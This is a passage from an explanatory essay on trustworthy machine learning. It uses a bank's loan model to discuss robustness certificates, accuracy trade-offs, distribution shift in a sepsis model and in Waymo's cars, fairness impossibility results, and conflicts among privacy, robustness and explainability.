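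This guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It also holds for any network, however complicated, because the proof uses only the votes. But the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that accepted everybody would earn a perfect certificate. It covers the smoothed model, which tends to be less accurate because noise hides detail. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to estimate the probabilities, and still accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

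On ImageNet they could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, and for 37% at a distance of 1. A distance of 0.5 is tiny. With colour values from 0 to 1, it lets someone change one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or every value in the picture by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data, no training method can avoid a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Their proof uses an invented source of data, illustrated here with loans. Each borrower is equally likely to repay (+1) or default (−1). One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the outcome with probability p. Each of n weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for borrowers who repay and −η for borrowers who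 default.

With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless because its random variation is much larger than its mean. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the outcome 99.9% of the time. A model built for accuracy will rely on this average and give little weight to the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

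Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06. The shift is too small to turn +1 into −1, so the strong feature keeps its sign. But it moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 for people who repay, and from −0.03 to 0.03 for people who default. The average of the weak features now gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for such data. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − d, then

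robust accuracy ≤ d × p / (1 − p)

For a standard accuracy of 99%, d is 0.01 and the ceiling is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

This happens because an attack produces cases that look exactly like rare unaltered ones. In unaltered data the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features then usually point to the right answer. A model that makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases has to follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The attack creates an indistinguishable conflict in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, so the model gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19% of all cases. In the other 5%, every feature now points to the wrong answer. A model could get these right only by going against all its features, which would make it do terribly on unaltered applications.

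The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as the required standard accuracy falls. A model with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while a model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. In this example, the bank could make its model much more robust by giving up four points of standard accuracy.

The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, that the weak ones are independent and normally distributed, and that the adversary can shift all of them by at least twice their mean. Under those assumptions, more data does not help. Real data may not meet them, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits, where ordinary training gave weight to weakly informative pixels and adversarial training did not. They also found that, compared with ordinary training, adversarial training could raise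 standard accuracy when there were few training examples but lowered it as the data grew.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness may both be possible on real pictures. In standard image collections, pictures from different classes differ by more than twice the permitted change. A function that varies slowly enough could therefore classify them all correctly and give the same answer after every permitted change. On this view, the trade-off arises because training methods fail to find such a function, or find one that works poorly on new pictures.

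The reply shows that a suitable function exists for those collections, but not how to find it. Still, the trend in Bunzel's data gives the reply some support. The average standard accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% for models published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. One combination of a robust and an ordinary classifier came within 4.3 percentage points of the best ordinary model. In Brooks's terms, the trade-off is essential in the invented data but may be accidental for pictures.

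Loans are a less promising case than pictures because the classes overlap. Two applicants can have the same income, debt and payment history, and one may repay while the other defaults, so the argument from separation does not apply. Unless the bank treats everyone alike, there will also always be some applicants close enough to the cut-off that a small change would alter their decision.

### When the patients are different

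A certificate would not have protected the bank in the recession that raised every borrower's real risk, because it would have remained valid while the bank's risk estimates became wrong. The recession caused a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which can happen without anyone intending it.

One of the best-known examples is a model that Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. It repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save the patient. The model was a logistic regression, like the bank's readable formula, but its details were proprietary. Epic had built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

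Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model on patients from elsewhere in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They counted only the scores the model gave before sepsis began.

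Their main measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, about one in eight, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them all. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the patients an alert could help most.

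We can't attribute the whole drop in AUC to different patients, because Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis and its onset differently, and a single hospital may be unusual. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A better threshold would have changed the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Refitting the model to local records might have improved the AUC.

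The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model, using a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Local training addresses the differences between hospitals, though a hospital's patients can also change over time.

Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), exposed a different weakness in Epic's model. Its AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but about 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it was close to chance. Some of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from records of what doctors already suspected.

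### Safe on average, barred from the freeway

Robustness also matters in conditions too rare to affect an average. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas, at 0.67 compared with an estimated 3.77. The company analysed its own record, but it used crash reports that the government requires and released the data so that others could check. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found that the cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

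On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

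These findings are compatible. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, so a freeway passenger can infer very little from the 82%. An average that included freeways could also hide the problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed lane and that an injury crash is 100 times as likely there. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, still 82% below the human figure, despite the much higher risk to a road worker in the closed lane.

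*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, which is reassuring, but 11 incidents is a small sample. If each incident had independently carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

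Fixing one rare failure at a time is slow. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars earlier in the year, after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had deployed a fix.

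Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes in late November. For now it keeps the cars off freeways, which makes them safer by narrowing the conditions they have to withstand. The bank could similarly send a loan officer any application unlike those in its training data. That would not detect the recession, because the applications would look the same as before. To detect it, the bank would have to keep comparing its estimates with the number of borrowers who default.

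## Why does improving one property often damage another?

A step that improves one property of a model can damage another. Adversarial training, for example, can make a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary cases. A bank that works on its loan model's fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability one at a time may therefore undo earlier improvements. Fairness is difficult even by itself, because it has several reasonable definitions and a bank usually can't meet them all.

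### Two measures of fairness

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of its two groups, which have default rates, or *base rates*, of 20% and 10%. The model refuses every applicant it classes as likely to default. Its *precision* is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and its *miss rate* is the share of would-be defaulters it accepts. To treat the groups alike, the bank's engineers aim for a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both groups.

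| | Group with 20% defaults | Group with 10% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulters refused | 120 | 60 |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 | 40 |
| Good borrowers in total | 800 | 900 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 10.0% | 4.4% |

In both groups, a refusal is equally likely to be correct, and the model catches the same share of defaulters. But a borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in the first group as in the second. The bottom row shows how often such borrowers are refused, which is called the *false-positive rate*. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the other three rates determine it.

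Call the base rate p, the precision v and the miss rate m. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the model refuses p(1 − m)N of them. For every correct refusal there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the (1 − p)N good borrowers gives

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never refuses a good borrower and one that never catches a defaulter.

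The bank can equalize the false-positive rates only by making something else unequal. To lower the first group's rate to 4.4% at the same precision, it must accept 73% of that group's defaulters, up from 40%. It could instead keep the miss rates equal and refuse 90 good borrowers in the second group, up from 40. Precision there would fall to 0.4, so most refusals in that group would be mistakes. In Brooks's terms this conflict is essential, because it follows from arithmetic and no algorithm can avoid it.

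The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, was a conflict of this kind. ProPublica compared false-positive rates and found that the program had labelled as higher-risk about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. The vendor compared precision, the share of defendants labelled higher-risk who did reoffend, which was similar at about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. To lower the false-positive rate for Black defendants to 23% at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 62% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of the 28% it did miss.

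Both sides calculated correctly. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false-positive rate, while a judge reading a score needs to know how often such scores are correct. The base rates are also disputable because they depend on whom the police catch. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that over-policing of Black neighbourhoods might distort predictions of reoffending. If so, the identity would still hold for the recorded rates, but a score that appeared fair in the records could be unfair.

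### Ten pairs of properties

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) examines how fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and *uncertainty quantification* can conflict. Uncertainty quantification means measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are. One method is *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. For a loan, the set might contain "repay", "default" or both.

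Cresswell finds that improving any one of the five properties can harm any of the others. The table gives some of Cresswell's examples, applied to the bank.

| Step the bank might take | Property at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model for unfairness | Privacy | The bank has to collect and store each applicant's group membership. |
| Correct unfairness during training | Robustness | Some applicants end up closer to the line between acceptance and refusal, so a smaller change can push them across it. |
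| Give reasons for decisions | Fairness | The reasons may be less faithful for one group than for the other. |
| Give reasons for decisions | Robustness | A small change to an application can alter the reasons without altering the decision. |
| Train the model to protect privacy | Explainability | Noise added in training can make post hoc explanations less faithful. |
| Train against adversarial examples | Uncertainty quantification | The model becomes less certain even about unaltered applications. |
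| Make conformal prediction equally reliable for both groups | Uncertainty quantification | The sets grow on average, which makes the model look less certain than it needs to. |

Three of Cresswell's conflicts deserve a closer look, because the mechanisms behind them show how far better tools might help.

### Private training and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of loan records that differ by one borrower. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

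P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding a borrower's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, so someone who studies the finished model will learn very little about whether that borrower was in the records.

The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of borrowers and works out a gradient for each one. A gradient here is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights so as to reduce the error on that borrower. The computer averages the gradients and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens, or *clips*, any gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

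clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

It then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping is necessary because the noise has to be large enough to hide any single borrower's influence, which could be enormous without a limit.

Clipping affects people unevenly because the model produces the longest gradients for the people it predicts worst. Suppose 90 borrowers in a batch of 100 each pull one weight up by 1. The other ten belong to a small group whose defaults follow a different pattern, and each pulls the weight down by 9. In ordinary training these pulls cancel out and the weight doesn't change. With the clipping limit C set to 1, the ten can pull down by only 1 each, so the net pull is 80 upward and the model moves towards the majority's pattern. The noise then does more harm to the small group, because it is larger relative to the combined gradient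 of ten people than to that of ninety.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Accuracy also fell more for rarer species in wildlife pictures and, in a language model, for users with larger vocabularies. It tended to fall most for classes that the model trained without privacy already predicted badly.

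Private training can lower accuracy much more for some groups than for others. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which it lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the well-represented classes and by 68 for the underrepresented class. But the same paper found that, on two sets of census records, minorities did not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, the ordinary model was less accurate for women, yet private training lowered accuracy more for men. This makes sense if the cause is the length of a group's gradients rather than the group's size, since a small group may well have larger gradients but doesn't have to. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) notes that earlier research had linked the unequal losses to groups with larger gradients.

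Some of the harm to very small groups is unavoidable. If removing one borrower can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11, removing five can change it by a factor of at most 1.65, so no private method can learn much that is specific to those five people. For a group of 50, the limit is a factor of 148, which hardly restricts learning. The harm to larger groups therefore comes mostly from how DP-SGD works, and different clipping rules, such as the one the 2020 paper proposes, might reduce it.

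Cresswell shows how a bank could miss the problem. At a fictional lender called SiloBank, the compliance team confirms that a new credit-card model is unbiased. The privacy team then asks for better protection, and the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD, so the compliance team's finding now applies to a model the bank has discarded.

### Robust models and their training data

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to discover whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack would show that someone had once borrowed from the bank. At a hospital, it could show that someone had been a patient.

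The simplest version of the attack works because models tend to be more confident about cases they trained on. The attacker enters a person's record and checks the probability the model gives to the actual outcome. If that probability is above some threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, showed why robust models are easier targets for attackers trying to find out what was in the training data. Adversarial training makes a model's predictions stable around each training example, which increases the influence of those examples on the model. This stability often fails to carry over to new examples. One robust image classifier withstood attacks on 96% of its training pictures but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a picture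 slightly and check the model's output. If its prediction stays confident, the picture was probably in the training data.

Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples. Three train the model on altered pictures found by a search, and three use proofs about the worst possible change. The table shows how often the most successful attack correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data. Half of the test records were, so random guessing would score 50%.

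| Pictures | Ordinary model | Defences that use a search | Defences that use proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 64.1–68.8% | 64.5–76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 58.8–64.5% | 50.6–52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 67.1–75.7% | Not tested on the full set |

All six defences increased the leak on faces, which is the result Cresswell cites, but the three defences with proofs reduced it on pictures of clothing. Song and colleagues attribute this reduction to poor learning, since a model that has learned little about its training data can leak little about it. These models got only 75% to 90% of their training pictures right, whereas the ordinary model got them all right. When the team trained one of these defences on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which it could fit, the attack's success rate was as high as 78.5%, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary model.

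The effect also grew with the amount of protection. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 66.5% of the time when the defence covered changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, and 75.7% when it covered changes of up to 8/255. The effect appeared in smartphone sensor data too, where the attack's success rate rose from 55.4% to 60.1% on recordings of people walking, sitting and climbing stairs. These figures are for an attacker who has found the best possible threshold, so a real attacker might do worse.

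### What the 95% measures

Cresswell argues that the conflict between privacy and robustness also runs the other way, because private training makes models less robust. Cresswell's most striking evidence is that DP-SGD reportedly raised the success rate of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95% in experiments by Boenisch and others. That would be very strange, since differential privacy exists to prevent these attacks, and an attack that succeeded 19% of the time would normally be worse than guessing.

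The original study, *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021), measured robustness, the subject of Cresswell's paragraph, and not membership inference. The researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits and then attacked them with adversarial examples. One attack starts from a picture that the network already misreads and moves step by step towards the real digit, using only the network's answers as a guide. With changes up to a straight-line distance of 1, it fooled an ordinary network on 19.1% of digits and one trained with differential privacy on 95.3%.

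They are also not typical, because the private network was one of three that Boenisch and colleagues used to demonstrate *gradient masking*. Most of its gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so they gave little useful guidance to attacks that follow them. The network could look robust until someone tried an attack that ignores gradients. Under another attack that uses gradients, the private network even seemed slightly more robust than the ordinary one, since fooling it every time took a change of 1.34, compared with 1.20.

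Other settings gave much smaller differences. With a tighter clipping limit and less noise, the gradient-free attack fooled a private network of the same design on 21.6% of digits at distance 1. At distance 2 it fooled the private network on 70.9% of digits, fewer than the 83.2% for the ordinary network. A second design was less robust with privacy at distance 1 but slightly more robust at distance 2. Private networks did worse in most comparisons, especially with loose clipping and heavy noise, but all the experiments used the same simple collection of digits.

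*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) argues the opposite. An earlier version of Cresswell's paper cited it as conflicting evidence, but the current version omits it from the corresponding passage. Private training can make a model less robust, but the jump from 19% to 95% is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Explanations that reveal training data

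An explanation reveals more about a model than its decision does, and an attacker can use that extra information. Suppose a neural network estimates a 20% risk of default for most people with a certain income, debt and payment history. One of them defaulted, and the network memorised the case during training, so it now estimates a 60% risk for that borrower's exact details. An attacker who enters those details and sees 60% may conclude only that the applicant is a bad risk. An explanation from LIME or SHAP also shows how the estimate responds when features change. If the estimate drops to 20% as soon as any detail changes, that borrower's record was probably in the training data.

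An attacker can learn to recognise such signs by training *shadow models*, imitations of the target whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker then compares explanations for records inside and outside that data to see how they differ. Cresswell cites several studies in which explanations made membership inference more effective, including attacks based on LIME, but gives no figures for how much. The risk is presumably greatest when outsiders can request many explanations, and much lower when, for example, a bank sends each refused applicant a single letter.

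One way to reduce the leak is to add noise to the explanation itself, but then the same applicant could receive different reasons on different days. Another is to train the network with DP-SGD, which provides a differential privacy guarantee that nothing later calculated from the model, including explanations, can weaken. This removes much of the conflict between privacy and explanation, although the noise added during training may make the network less accurate and its explanations less faithful. DP-SGD also protects only the training data. If SHAP fills in withheld features with the real incomes and debts of other applicants, those people need separate protection.

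### How much do the examples prove?

Cresswell's survey shows that conflicts exist and that a bank can't assume five separately tested improvements will work together, but it doesn't show how common or how large the conflicts are. Cresswell chose the examples to show harm, describes the review as selective, and acknowledges that some interactions are helpful. Most combinations could still be harmless, even though Cresswell found a harmful case for every pair.

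These examples do not show that the conflicts are inevitable. The strongest evidence against inevitability comes from Song and colleagues, who added a term to adversarial training that encourages the network to treat altered and unaltered pictures alike. On clothing pictures, this raised the network's accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the success of membership inference from 64.5% to 51.5%. Membership inference succeeded 57.1% of the time against the ordinary model, so the network was both more robust and more private, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 87.0% compared with 92.2%. The same change helped less on faces, where membership inference still succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary model. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between privacy and robustness is fundamental.

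Properties can reinforce each other in other ways. Cresswell notes that adversarial training often gives image models features that people find easier to interpret, and that correcting unfairness can protect against standard membership attacks, though not against attacks that take group membership into account. Binkyte and colleagues (2025) point out that counterfactual explanations can help auditors find out why a model treats a group badly. The combined effect of two methods depends on the methods, the data and the threat, so the bank would have to measure it.

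### Stability under which changes?

Another result from Song and colleagues may point to a common cause. They tested a defence that adds noise inside the network, using mathematics from differential privacy, and found that it also made membership inference easier. The same mathematics can provide either robustness or privacy without providing the other. In this defence, the noise keeps the output stable when someone changes a few pixels, but privacy requires the model to be stable when someone removes a person from the training data.

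In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) build a general account on this idea by treating each property as a demand for *invariance*, meaning that a model's behaviour should stay the same under certain changes. Fairness requires stability when a protected attribute such as age or sex changes, privacy when one person's record enters or leaves the training data, and robustness when the model moves to a different environment, such as another hospital. Explainability requires invariance only to irrelevant changes, while the output should respond to relevant ones in an understandable way.

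Accuracy on past data conflicts with all of these, because a model can improve it by using any clue that happened to work. Suppose postcodes help the bank predict defaults, partly because they reflect local unemployment and partly because they reveal group membership. Using them makes the estimates more accurate but less fair. Forcing the estimates to be independent of group membership would also suppress the information about unemployment.

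Binkyte and colleagues propose modelling causes as a remedy. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a chain of arrows is a path. With such a graph, the bank could block the path from group membership through postcode and keep the one from unemployment to default. In this case, it might replace postcodes with the local unemployment rate. Causes should also keep predicting defaults when conditions change, whereas accidental correlations may not. Binkyte and colleagues cite earlier work in which models based on causal features resisted membership inference better and lost less accuracy when noise was added to protect privacy.

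Some researchers argue that causal reasoning becomes necessary once a system has to meet several demands at once, such as explainability and robustness, because past data alone generally can't show which correlations are accidental. For example, a bank's records might show that people with old phones default more often, but not whether a new phone would make anyone more likely to repay.

The account explains the postcode example well and partly explains why privacy noise harms small groups, whose patterns the data support only weakly. But no graph can change the mathematical identity that links false-positive rates to base rates. It can at most help the bank decide which of the unequal rates to worry about.

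### A simulated hospital

To illustrate their case, Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 cases in which a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects readmission in three ways: through laboratory results, through insurance type, and directly. Only the path through laboratory results counts as fair. Hospitals differ in policies that affect readmission and in measurement quirks that do not. The team compared five methods and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

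| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses every available clue | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds noise to every feature | Loses accuracy, and an attacker can still partly infer a patient's insurance |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises predictions that differ by age group | Much fairer but less accurate, and relies more on measurement quirks |
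| Partial causal method | Varies insurance in the training data and adds four invented hospitals | Best on robustness |
| Full causal method | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The team measured robustness on a hospital that was not in any model's training data. The quirk averaged about 0 and 1.5 at the two training hospitals and about 3 at the new one, so a model that relied on it made errors there. The partial method did best, even without the full graph, because its training covered a wider range of hospitals.

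The full causal method won four out of five comparisons, but the appendix shows that the scoring favoured it. The explainability score is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital. The full method uses only those features, so it automatically scores 1.0. The fairness score measures how much predictions change with insurance, and the privacy score measures how well an attacker can infer insurance. The full method ignores insurance, which improves both scores. It also had an advantage in accuracy because it alone received the hospital as a feature, while the other methods had to infer it from the quirk.

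Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the simulation a stylised proof of concept. They used one artificial dataset with simple linear relationships and did not vary its structure or settings. Testing a different privacy threat, such as membership inference, might change the ranking and would typically favour formal differential privacy. A proper test of explainability would need human participants. The simulation shows that a causal model can satisfy several demands together when they share a cause and the modeller knows that cause.

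Real banks don't have that knowledge, so they would have to get the graph from experts or estimate it from data, and a wrong arrow could make the model ignore something it should use. Methods that need no graph, such as training in many environments, also rely on assumptions. If every branch's records have the same distortion, the model may treat the distortion as a stable cause.

Even a correct graph would not settle every argument about fairness. It might show that group membership affects default through income, because one group earns less. Binkyte and colleagues (2025) accept that people may object to using a causal relationship even when it is real, and they describe two outlooks behind such disagreements, "what you see is what you get" and "we are all equal". Under the first, the bank can use incomes as they are, while under the second it should correct for the history that made them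 unequal.

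## Who needs an explanation, and does it help them?

The simulated hospital had no doctors, so it could not show whether a more explainable model would help anyone make better decisions. Only experiments with people can show that. Different people also want to know different things about the same model, so an explanation that satisfies a rejected applicant may be useless to an auditor. People can find an explanation clear and convincing without making better decisions, although explanations have helped when they made the model's answer easy to check.

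### One refusal, five readers

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. IBM researchers made a similar point in the title of a 2019 paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a typical member of some group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. By this definition, a list of SHAP scores might be an explanation for an engineer but not for an applicant.

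*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts readers into developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as customers. It recommends sparse autoencoders only for developers and counterfactuals only for the other three groups. The table applies a similar scheme to the bank's network and lists regulators separately.

| Reader | Main question | Explanation that helps | Why it fails someone else |
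|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What makes the network go wrong? | Attribution scores across many applications, or a study of the network's internal parts | An applicant can't tell from it how to get a loan. |
| Loan officer | Is this estimate right? | The records behind it, and the outcomes of similar past loans | An auditor can't judge the whole network from one case. |
| Refused applicant | Are the facts correct, and what would change the decision? | The missed payments on file, and a counterfactual | A loan officer can't tell from it whether the estimate is right. |
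| Auditor | Does the network treat both groups properly? | Error rates for each group, and access to the network for further tests | An applicant can't learn the reason for one refusal from it. |
| Regulator | Does the bank control its lending properly, and who answers for it? | Records of the network's purpose, tests, limits and responsible managers | A developer can't find a bug with it. |

Suppose the bank gives the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor the same counterfactual, that a debt of 10,000 would have led to acceptance. The applicant can plan around this. The loan officer learns where the network's cut-off lies but not whether it is in the right place. Even with a thousand such explanations, the auditor would still have to measure what share of good borrowers the bank refuses in each group. The applicant could learn nothing about this refusal from those rates, which were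 10.0% and 4.4% in the earlier example.

Roles are only a rough guide to what people need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes lists like this one for confusing expertise with needs and for treating roles as fixed. For example, an auditor may want to examine individual applications as closely as a developer does, but have much less technical knowledge. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles, as when a developer helps with an audit.

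Even the right kind of explanation fails if the reader doesn't understand the features in it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that explains a refusal by citing low "income" and low "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. The team used data from 1,440 people to develop a questionnaire that a bank can use to find unclear features before it builds a model. The questionnaire measures how well people think they understand a feature, so someone who confidently misreads "debt" as monthly repayments would still give it a high score.

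The bank can't rely on asking people which explanations they want, either. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, describe a "why-not mentality" known from earlier research. People tend to say yes when someone offers an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks, such as the time it takes to read.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

Feeling that one understands a model is different from trusting it, and neither guarantees using it well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines *appropriate reliance* as accepting a correct prediction or correcting a wrong one. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong prediction, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one.

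A little arithmetic shows how an explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. Let q be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of correct advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they correct. Then

accuracy of the final decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × r

Suppose the bank's network is right in 80% of cases. Loan officers accept 80% of its correct recommendations and overturn 60% of its wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 0.64 + 0.12 = 76% of cases. The bank then adds a persuasive explanation to every recommendation. The officers feel they understand the network better and trust it more. They now accept 85% of the correct recommendations but overturn only 40% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is still 0.68 + 0.08 = 76%. To improve their decisions, the explanations would have to look different to the officers when the network is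 wrong.

A sensible loan decision can turn out badly. An officer might follow the network's advice and accept an applicant with a 10% risk of default, who then defaults. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved correct, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following it was reasonable beforehand. The officer's reliance was inappropriate by the outcome-graded standard, though it may have been appropriate by the strategy-graded one. Most experiments use the outcome-graded standard because it is easier to measure.

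### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether a model as simple as the bank's original formula avoids these problems. In them, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups, one of which had no model. The other four saw the same predictions, but differed in whether the formula used two features or eight and whether they could see its weights.

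People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in the formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. When the team repeated the experiment with lower prices and 750 new people, the difference in confidence disappeared but the other results held.

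The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The team suspected information overload, with the details of the formula distracting people from how unusual the apartment was.

The last two experiments support this. People who saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes if they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost vanished. A bank might therefore gain more by flagging unusual applications than by showing loan officers the formula. But the participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property, and professionals might notice more.

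### Do people and AI decide better together?

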